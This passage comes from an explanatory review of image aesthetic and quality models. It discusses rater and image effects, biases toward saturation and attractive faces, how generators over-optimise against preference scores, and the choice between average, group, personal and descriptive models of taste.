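| Crowd workers | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Start with the photographers and the phone pictures, at 0.1. Changing only the raters adds 0.3, and changing only the images adds 0.2. If the two effects were independent, changing both would give 0.6. The actual figure is 1.0, so 0.4 is left over. Statisticians call this an interaction:

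0.9 = 0.3 (raters) + 0.2 (images) + 0.4 (interaction)

One possible explanation is that the saturated contest photographs are mostly sunsets, which crowd workers love but photographers are tired of. If so, a model would develop the strong preference for saturation only when trained on crowd workers' ratings of those photographs.

How much of the difference comes from the raters and how much from the images depends on the starting point. Starting from the crowd workers and the contest photographs, changing only the raters reduces the difference by 0.7 and changing only the images reduces it by 0.6, which together is more than the whole difference. Saying that a third of the difference comes from the raters would therefore be misleading without all four numbers.

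Interactions are also hard to measure. The estimate combines four averages, so if each has a standard error of 0.1 and their errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 0.2. An interaction of 0.4 would then be barely distinguishable from chance.

The four numbers still don't show whether anyone likes saturation itself. To test this, the crowd workers could rate copies of the contest photographs that differ only in saturation, by as much as the original groups did. If they preferred the more saturated copies by 0.3, the other 0.7 of their original preference would come from sunsets and whatever else goes with strong colour in that pool.

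### Changing the raters or the question

In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023) tested how well an aesthetic dataset's existing labels predicted new pairwise choices. The labels fitted some people significantly better than others, and the researchers found it difficult to predict which people. Two groups with the same average preference may therefore contain many people who don't share it.

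*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reports an experiment on whether the wording of the question affects how people rank faces. The 47 participants ranked sets of four faces, which they believed were all AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The researchers then compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that faults in the generated faces couldn't affect the result.

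Under both instructions, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so the wording seems to have changed the strength of the preference without creating it. The evidence is fairly weak because the groups were small and different people answered each question. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match. Offerman found no clear effect of wording with her building images, but her test could have missed an effect of this kind.

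The instructions for ImageReward's annotators put less weight on personal taste, and its scores are less closely related to attractiveness than those of the other preference models in the study. The paper suggests that the instructions may be the reason. But ImageReward also differed in its raters, images and network, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

### Changing the picture and keeping the content

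Audits of existing images, such as the one Taylor and colleagues ran on museum collections, make it hard to separate a picture's style from its subject. *DEAR* (Plohotnuk, Panshin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having people compare different versions of the same photograph. It used 5,000 photographs from MIT-Adobe FiveK, in which five photography students had each adjusted the colours, brightness and contrast of every picture. With an automatic version from Adobe Photoshop, there were six versions of each photograph.

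Six versions of each photograph make 15 pairs. Crowd workers answered the question "Which image is preferable?" for each pair, with 25 votes per pair and 13,648 people taking part in total. Subject and composition were practically the same in both pictures, so they couldn't explain a preference.

People's preferences were somewhat consistent. One student's versions won 57.9% of their comparisons and another's only 43.7%. The most successful student also changed the most settings, 11.5 per photograph on average. But the student who changed the fewest, 7.8, still won 52.1%, so the choice of changes evidently mattered as well as the number.

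Technical quality models did not reliably predict these choices. LIQE's scores predicted the preferred version in 73% of pairs. Total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels and rises with contrast and fine texture, did equally well. LIQE's success on these pairs may therefore come more from sensitivity to contrast than from any finer assessment of how a photograph should look.

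Networks trained on DEAR's votes reached an accuracy of 0.81. Plohotnuk and colleagues estimated the highest possible accuracy by repeatedly drawing new sets of votes from the existing ones and checking how often the majority stayed the same. The average was 0.896, and they put the practical ceiling at about 0.89.

That ceiling is probably a little too high. If the population is evenly split on a pair, 15 of the 25 voters might still happen to choose the left version. New votes drawn from those 25 would then give the left version a majority about 85% of the time, but no model could predict the original majority better than a coin toss. The trained networks may therefore be closer to the limit than the two figures suggest.

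The network trained on DEAR did badly on older datasets of damaged photographs, and models built to assess damage did badly on DEAR. The table shows their rank correlations with human ratings for versions of the same photograph.

| Model | KADID-10k | LIVE | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARNIQA | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| LIQE | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Network trained on DEAR | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.78 |

This is good evidence that the two tasks reward different things. It is weaker evidence about the ratings alone, because the networks also have different designs, and the one trained on DEAR takes two pictures as input.

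Some properties are also confounded in DEAR because the students changed several settings together. A version with stronger colours, for example, may also have had more contrast. All six versions were reasonable attempts, and the researchers note that the dataset has no extremely saturated or badly underexposed pictures.

One of their models shows why extreme pictures are needed. It combined CLIP embeddings, image features and the students' settings in a formula that was linear in the settings, so the highest-scoring version of any photograph has every setting at its minimum or maximum. If people prefer the slightly more colourful of two tasteful versions, a linear formula keeps raising the score as colour increases, far beyond anything they saw. A generator trained on such a score would produce garish pictures even though every vote was sincere.

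*Attractive Faces* tested single properties more directly, using an image editor to vary 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 faces, which gave 16,000 pictures. Of the 40, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of HPSv2.1 (0.68) and PickScore (0.64). The editor learned these attributes from labelled celebrity photographs, in which attractiveness probably goes with youth and make-up, so changing attractiveness may also have changed those. But HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness (0.35) in two collections of unedited photographs, so faults in the editing can't be the whole explanation.

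Some properties are hard to edit in a finished picture. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) instead generated images from prompts that differed in the person's gender or ethnicity, to test whether reward models had learned biases from the preference datasets used to train them. This gives less control than editing because changing a word in the prompt can also change the background or lighting.

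### Separating the encoder from the ratings

When a preference model starts from an existing encoder, researchers can measure the encoder's preferences before training it on ratings. *Attractive Faces* did this with CLIP, the starting point for PickScore and HPSv2.1. Attractiveness wasn't among the five attributes most strongly correlated with CLIP's scores, which suggests that these models acquired their preference for attractive faces from people's choices.

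The paper also uses the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor as a control. This model was trained on AVA's votes and two other sets of human ratings, although the paper describes it as not trained on human preference data. Its different results may therefore reflect different ratings, so they are weak evidence about the encoder.

Part of HPS's preference for pictures of White people seems to have been present already in CLIP, the encoder from which it was trained. *Bias at the End of the Score* started with noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor, then adjusted the noise to raise a chosen model's score. Adjusting for HPS changed 89.2% of the pictures that had shown a non-White person into pictures of a White person, compared with 36.2% for CLIP. Training on people's choices seems to have made the effect much stronger. But CLIP's encoder also classified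 the people in the pictures, so some of the 36.2% may be changes that affected the classifier more than what a viewer would see.

Measuring an encoder before training doesn't show how much a different encoder would change the finished model. Researchers have tested the effect of changing the base model in reward models for text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained on different base models differed in their values, and that these differences persisted even with identical data and settings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that text reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, whichever of the study's preference datasets they were trained on. Image encoders might have similar effects, but these results can't show how large they would be.

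### Amplified preferences and exploited errors

Optimisation can push a generator towards a certain look either by strengthening a preference the quality model already had or by finding images that the model scores wrongly. These two cases need different fixes. Comparing the model's scores for ordinary images with what happens during optimisation helps to tell them apart.

In one experiment, *Attractive Faces* gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". PixArt-α followed the prompt at first, and a separate classifier rated its faces 0.15 on average for attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of adjusting the starting noise to raise HPSv2.1's score, the average was 0.87. HPSv2.1 had already given attractive faces higher scores in the editing test, so the adjustment seems to have amplified an existing preference. The grids that appeared when Abud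 and colleagues guided SDXL with HyperIQA are more likely to have come from exploiting errors in HyperIQA's scoring.

*Bias at the End of the Score* adds a useful control, an untrained reward that only increases fine detail. If a change in the pictures appears with both this reward and a trained one, the optimisation method or the generator may be causing it.

Scores from other models aren't enough to rule out that optimisation has exploited a model's errors. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, ImageReward and PickScore failed to detect over-optimisation.

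### When quality models disagree

Comparing several ready-made models takes much less work than retraining one. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) provide an early example in *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization*, which introduced LyCORIS, a library for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion. To compare fine-tuning methods, they tried three image quality models: LIQE, a version of MANIQA trained on KonIQ-10k, and an artefact scorer trained on ratings of AI-generated images.

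LIQE and MANIQA tended to score anime images higher than other images, while the artefact scorer tended to score them lower. The three models' scores correlated only weakly, even after Yeh and colleagues left out the anime characters and the images of particular art styles. None of the models consistently scored real images above generated ones, and MANIQA often scored generated images higher, even when they had noticeable faults. Yeh and colleagues left all three models out of their main experiments.

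The anime results have been attributed to the training data, because LIQE and MANIQA had learned only from photographs. This is plausible, since drawings have clean edges and no camera noise, and a model that learned to mark down noise and blur could easily score them too high. But the three models also differ in their networks, raters and questions, and nobody retrained one with drawings added. Comparing models is a good way to find a suspicious preference, but a disagreement can't show which model is wrong or why.

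### Trying aesthetic models in a phone camera

In *Human centered AI art* (2026), Goree argues that testing aesthetic models against stored ratings is backwards, because people's preferences are less stable than the programs that predict them. He proposes letting people judge the models directly. For *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application* (2025), Goree, Domingo and Crandall built a camera app without a shutter button. It took a photograph every second and kept it if an aesthetic model scored it at least 10% above the average of the previous ten.

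Twelve students walked around with the app and tried four models. Model A measured only how many sharp edges a picture had, and model B used simple features such as colour and lightness. Models C and D were neural networks trained on AVA.

On AVA's own test images, D was clearly the best, with a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.30 for C. But seven participants named C as a favourite and six named D, with some naming both. Goree and colleagues say that this contradicts the benchmark. A difference of one vote is too small to support that conclusion, though participants showed no clear preference for D despite its lead on the benchmark.

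The way the app chose photographs also affected the comparison. If a model's scores barely change from one scene to the next, they rarely rise 10% above the recent average, and the app keeps few pictures. Participants called model B "picky" and "stoic", which may reflect the narrow range of its scores more than its preferences. The researchers recommend putting all models' scores on a similar scale in future studies.

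The study was most useful for finding preferences to test. Four participants noticed that A or B didn't photograph the person with them. One asked whether a model had been trained only on landscapes. Another saw that D reacted to red and blue cars, and guessed that its training images contained many of them. Recolouring the car in a single photograph would show whether the colour matters, and counting cars in AVA would help check the guess about D's training images.

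### What researchers rarely test and what a buyer can check

Published studies of image quality models rarely have two groups of raters judge two pools of images, or ask the same people two questions about the same images. When researchers compare encoders on the same ratings, they usually report which one predicts the ratings best and seldom measure whether the encoders lead to different preferences. Tests of optimised images often rely on other quality models because human judgements cost more.

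Someone who buys a ready-made model usually can't retrain it or see its individual ratings. Several checks need only its scores:

- Edited copies. The buyer takes about 100 typical images, makes copies with saturation from 50% to 200% of the original, and plots the average score. If the score is still rising at 200%, training a generator on it will reward garish colour. The same check works for sharpness, brightness and background blur.
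- People's choices among the same copies. If the intended users like 120% best and the score peaks at 180%, the buyer knows which way the model will push a generator and roughly how far.
- Selection. The buyer generates 16 pictures for each of 200 prompts and asks people to compare the highest-scoring one with one picked at random. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a win rate of 65% would be clear evidence that the score is useful. If the win rate falls when the buyer selects from 64 pictures instead of 16, the score may already be past the point of over-optimisation.
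- A second model trained on different ratings. The pictures on which the two models disagree most are the ones to look at first.

The buyer can also ask the seller who rated the images, what question the raters answered and what kinds of images they saw. If the model starts from an open encoder such as CLIP, the buyer can use the edited copies to test whether the encoder also matches a picture more closely to a phrase like "a good photo" as saturation rises.

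These checks can reveal a preference and show whether the buyer's own users share it, but not whether the original raters liked strong colour or the question encouraged them to reward it. To find that out, the buyer would need to get the original images and question, then have new raters judge the images using both that question and a different one.

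## Deciding whose taste a quality model should represent

A test with edited copies works well if a buyer's users like roughly the same amount of colour. But suppose half of them give a warm version of a picture a 9 and a cool version a 3, the other half do the opposite, and everyone gives a neutral version a 7. The neutral version has the highest average, 7 against 6 for each of the others, although it is nobody's favourite. With a separate model for each half, everyone could get the version they rate a 9.

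A developer has four main options:

- One average model for everybody.
- A model for each group, such as an age group or a country.
- A model for each person.
- Descriptive scores for properties such as saturation or photorealism, which leave it to the user to decide how much of each is good.

### How much taste people share

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) measured the disagreement in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They had 95 women aged 19 to 33 rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, then rate them all again a week later. The second round let the researchers distinguish personal taste from careless answers, because a woman who rates a painting two points higher than the others do in both weeks probably does like it more.

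The table shows how the variance in the ratings divides up for the half of the women who rated by their own taste.

| Source of the variance | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Some pictures are more popular with everyone (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Some people like particular pictures more (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some people give higher ratings overall | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Differences between the two sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
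| Unexplained | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Private taste accounts for about 75% of private and shared taste combined for abstract art (46.5/(46.5 + 15.9)) and 36% for faces.

These figures also show how much a personal model could gain. If a model predicted the average rating of every picture exactly, its correlation with one typical person's ratings would be the square root of shared taste / (shared taste + private taste + unexplained variance). (A person's overall generosity is left out because it doesn't affect the correlation.) That gives 0.43 for abstract art and 0.71 for faces. A model that also predicted the person's private taste exactly would reach 0.86 and 0.89, so personalisation could improve predictions a lot for abstract art and much less for faces.

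*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a larger and older sample, Australian twins with an average age of 45. Differences between individuals explained 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These percentages include differences in how generously people rate images overall. Leder and colleagues' figures, calculated the same way, are about 60% for abstract art and 36% for faces.

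These percentages depend on which pictures people see, so they aren't fixed properties of art or faces. Leder and colleagues chose pictures that varied in appeal, because a set of equally popular pictures would leave little shared taste to measure. Most of a modern generator's pictures are fairly good, so private taste may matter more for them than for a random set of photographs.

A reliable average can hide disagreement between raters. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports beauty ratings for OASIS, a standard set of photographs for research on emotion. When the researchers split the raters randomly into halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, but any two individuals' ratings correlated at only about 0.40 on average. With enough raters, individual differences in taste cancel out of the average.

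### The case for one average

An average model is simple and inexpensive. It needs no personal data, works immediately for new users, and can learn from a dataset in which nobody rated more than a few pictures. It should also work well on faults that almost everyone dislikes, such as a hand with seven fingers.

It is unclear how much people agree about bad pictures. *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced PARA, a dataset of 31,220 photographs with about 25 ratings each from a pool of 438 people. The raters agreed most about photographs with average scores above 4 out of 5, and less about the rest, including the worst. They also found low-scoring photographs harder to judge, and some said they could barely make out the scene. People may still agree that such a photograph is bad while disagreeing about how bad it is, and that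 agreement is enough for a filter that only removes the worst pictures.

Wide agreement also doesn't settle whether a generator should follow a preference. Taste in faces is more widely shared than taste in abstract art, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* found that preference models reward attractive faces regardless of the caption. A developer could accept that most people share this preference and still not want every nurse or bus driver in a generated picture to look like a fashion model.

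### Is the average the correct answer?

*Correct for Whom?*, by Goree and colleagues, traces the use of average ratings to Immanuel Kant, who held that when we call something beautiful, we imply that every rational person should feel the same. He thought people disagree because personal interests such as desire get in the way, and that setting those aside would leave a judgement everyone shares. Goree and colleagues argue that aesthetic assessment treats the average rating as this shared judgement and the differences between people as noise. Many personalised models keep the same idea, because they start from the average and add a correction for the individual.

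Feminist philosophers object that supposedly universal standards of taste tend to reflect the people who set them. Kant wrote that women have a natural affinity for the beautiful and men for the sublime, which now looks like an 18th-century European prejudice. An average of ratings has a similar problem if most of the raters are hobby photographers or AI enthusiasts.

Goree and colleagues tested the two views. If the Kantian view is right, average scores should predict everyone's choices about equally well, and people's interests should explain the exceptions. If the feminist critique is right, the averages should match some people's choices better than others', for reasons that are hard to predict. The researchers asked 165 people which of two photographs they enjoyed more. Participants could also say that they liked both, liked neither or found the two too different. The photographs came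 from AADB, an older dataset with average aesthetic scores. Those scores predicted 42.7% of the answers on average, ranging from 28.75% to 57.5% across individuals.

Chance could produce this range, which Goree and colleagues take as support for the feminist critique. The percentages imply that each person's figure comes from 80 pairs, which gives it a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. Even if the scores suited everyone equally well, the lowest and highest figures among 165 people would probably be near 28% and 57%.

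Their test of personalisation is stronger evidence. They adjusted an existing aesthetic model to each person using 20 of that person's choices. Average accuracy barely changed, but its standard deviation across people rose from 6.5 to 12.9 points, far more than chance would produce. Personalisation improved the predictions for some people and worsened them for others.

The researchers also tried to predict when a person's choice would disagree with the AADB scores. Age, gender, race, education, first language and the content of the photographs together explained only 2.3% of the variation, and none of the demographic factors was significant. Demographic groups could still differ in taste. If women agreed with the scores mainly on portraits and men mainly on landscapes, both groups could agree equally often overall. Most participants also came through a mailing list at one American university,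 so they may have been too similar for group differences to show.

### When the user asks for an ugly picture

An average is hardest to defend when it overrides an explicit request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested how quality models handle such requests, using pictures that were meant to be bleak, blurred, badly lit or otherwise unconventional. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to ask for two to four qualities that rating guidelines usually describe as bad. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. The researchers gave several quality models the rewritten prompt and both pictures, and checked which picture scored higher.

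A large vision-language model decided which picture matched the rewritten prompt better. Its decisions agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The table shows how often each model gave the better-matching picture the higher score.

| Model | Trained on human preferences? | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
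| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

Like CLIP, BLIP matches images with text and serves as a starting point for preference models. Both scored high, which shows that even these fairly small networks could handle the prompts, so the failures of HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 probably come from preference training. PickScore was also trained on preferences but did much better, so such training doesn't have to cause such a large drop.

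The way HPSv3's developers selected raters and pairs may have contributed. They required annotators to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, then dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Guo and colleagues point out that these steps remove the answers most likely to show unconventional taste.

A more controlled test compared a picture of a happy person with versions edited to make the person sad, angry or fearful, changing as little else as possible. HPSv3 gave the higher score to the picture that matched the prompt only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The rates for BLIP were 96%, 79% and 95%.

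The bias also affects image generators. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as reward models. In about 64% of cases, its picture from the rewritten prompt showed the requested qualities no better than its picture from the ordinary caption. Flux Krea, a version tuned to the taste of one company's team, did best among the FLUX models. The Krea team had argued that averaging people's preferences leads to a compromise that satisfies nobody. Flux Krea's result supports this argument only weakly, because the model also started from a different version of FLUX with less earlier tuning.

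Guo and colleagues then tested 2,928 real photographs from AVA with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure. They had an image generator make a clean version of each from a caption that left out the style. HPSv3 scored the clean versions 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15, even though the scoring prompt asked for the photograph's style. Some of this gap could come from a preference for AI-generated pictures over photographs, so clean photographs of the same subjects would have been a better comparison.

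Guo and colleagues dispute that blur and bad lighting are simply faults. They argue that only a lack of clarity might count as a technical fault, and that photographers use even blur on purpose, for example to show motion. They accept that a generator should make attractive pictures by default, since most users want them, but not when a user has asked for something else.

That position is reasonable, though the experiments don't show how often the problem arises in practice, because a language model wrote the unusual prompts. The results also don't mean that developers must give up on average taste. A developer could keep the average for prompts that leave the style open, and prioritize a separate score for prompt-following when the user specifies a style.

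### A model for each group

A group model seems like a natural compromise, since it needs less data than a personal model and can still represent a minority. The simplest version is to tell a general AI model which group the user belongs to. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 19 multimodal models, which take both images and text as input. The models judged PARA's photographs for technical quality, aesthetic appeal and the emotion they evoke, first with no information about the viewer and then with the viewer's gender, age or education in the prompt. The researchers compared the answers with those of PARA's raters from each group.

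When given no information about the viewer, 17 of the 19 models came closest to women's answers on all three tasks. On aesthetic appeal, 17 also came closest to the answers of people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to those of people with a university education.

These counts are less dramatic than they sound. With two genders, a model always matches one better than the other, however small the gap. The 19 models also aren't 19 independent tests, because they were all compared with the same raters. If the women in PARA happened to give more typical answers than the men, almost any competent model would match them better.

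When the prompt stated a gender, 17 models came closest to men on the emotion task. Of the 15 models for which Li and colleagues list changes, 13 gave answers for women that were less like women's actual answers when the gender was stated. Gemini 2.0 Flash's similarity to women fell by 0.378, while its similarity to men rose by only 0.027. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted fear more often for women, younger people and those with less education. These models seem to have relied on stereotypes instead of knowledge of what the groups feel. All of them are well over a year old, so current ones may do better.

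Larger models changed their answers less from one group to another. Li and colleagues count this as less bias, but a model that ignored the viewer would get a perfect score on that measure. If groups differ in taste, a model that represents them well should give different answers for each. The researchers acknowledge this, so they also measure how closely the models' answers match people's answers.

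Ratings from real members of each group would avoid the stereotypes, but a group average still hides differences within the group. Taylor and colleagues note the same problem with national surveys of values. These differences can be large even in a group narrower than most developers would define. Leder and colleagues' participants were all young women, mostly psychology students at the University of Vienna, yet private taste made up about three-quarters of their taste in abstract art. Group models make most sense where members share something relevant to the pictures, such as knowledge of a painting tradition.

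### A model for each person

Most personalised aesthetic models start with a general one. Yang and colleagues first trained a network on PARA's average scores, then trained it further on one person's ratings of 10 or 100 photographs. They tested it on 50 other photographs the same person had rated, and repeated this for 40 randomly chosen people.

They also tried giving the network the person's score on a ten-item personality questionnaire. The table shows the average rank correlation with a person's own ratings.

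| Information about the person | SRCC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| 10 ratings | 0.681 |
| 100 ratings | 0.695 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.691 |
| Questionnaire and 100 ratings | 0.705 |

Ten personal ratings made practically no difference, and 100 raised the correlation by only 0.014. Replacing the small network ResNet-18 with the more modern Swin Small raised it by 0.038 without any personal data. A developer with a limited budget would have done better to improve the general model first.

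The questionnaire appears to help almost as much as 100 ratings, but part of its benefit may be unrelated to individual taste. Adding personality information also improved the network's predictions of the average scores, from 0.879 to 0.886.

Personal taste may matter more than these small gains suggest. One hundred ratings may be too few, or further training of the whole network may be a poor way to learn from them. PARA's raters judged an average of about 1,800 photographs each, so researchers could test whether 1,000 ratings work much better. Photographs may also leave less room for personal taste than art does. *On the Role of Individual Differences* (2025) uses both PARA and LAPIS, a set of 11,723 artworks rated by 578 people, which makes it possible to study personalisation on both kinds of image.

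A personal model that works well could still narrow what its user sees. Training can turn a mild preference into a near-uniform look, whether the preference belongs to a majority or to one person. Someone who picks muted pictures 60% of the time could end up seeing almost nothing else. If the model then learns only from reactions to muted pictures, it can't detect that the person has grown tired of them. Guo and colleagues worry that users of an average model gradually adapt to the majority's taste, and users of a personal model could similarly become stuck with their own past taste.

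This effect is hypothetical, but a simple precaution would help. A generator could leave one picture in five unpersonalised and ask the user to rate those too. The user would see more variety, and the model would get ratings for pictures the user would not otherwise have seen.

### Describing pictures instead of judging them

Taylor and colleagues think any single number for aesthetic quality will be deeply flawed, so they propose scores that measure descriptive properties of a picture instead of how good it is. A score for photorealism, for example, would help both a user who wants a convincing photograph and one who wants to avoid that look. They see an early example of this approach in AVA, whose creators grouped some of the contests into 14 photographic styles, such as motion blur and long exposure.

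Descriptive scores would also make a developer's choices easier to see. A developer who reports keeping "the most photorealistic quarter of the images" makes a claim that others can check and disagree with, while calling the same images "the most aesthetic quarter" hides the preference for photorealism. Taylor and colleagues expect companies to resist such scores, because a company that wants to call its generator the best has little reason to say that different generators suit different purposes.

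A descriptive score can still be wrong. A program can calculate saturation from the pixels, but measuring photorealism requires human ratings, which can be skewed by the choice of raters, questions and images. Taylor and colleagues suggest relabelling the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor as a measure of photorealism, but this would mislead users in a new way, because its scores for museum art don't fit that description.

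Descriptive scores also don't determine which picture is best. Someone has to decide how saturated a picture should be when the prompt doesn't specify it, and most users won't want to set a dozen sliders. The options therefore work better together. A developer could use average ratings to remove pictures with obvious faults, let users control style through descriptive scores, and offer a personal model to users who have rated enough pictures. The default settings would still represent somebody's taste, so the developer should disclose whose ratings they come from and make the settings easy to change.
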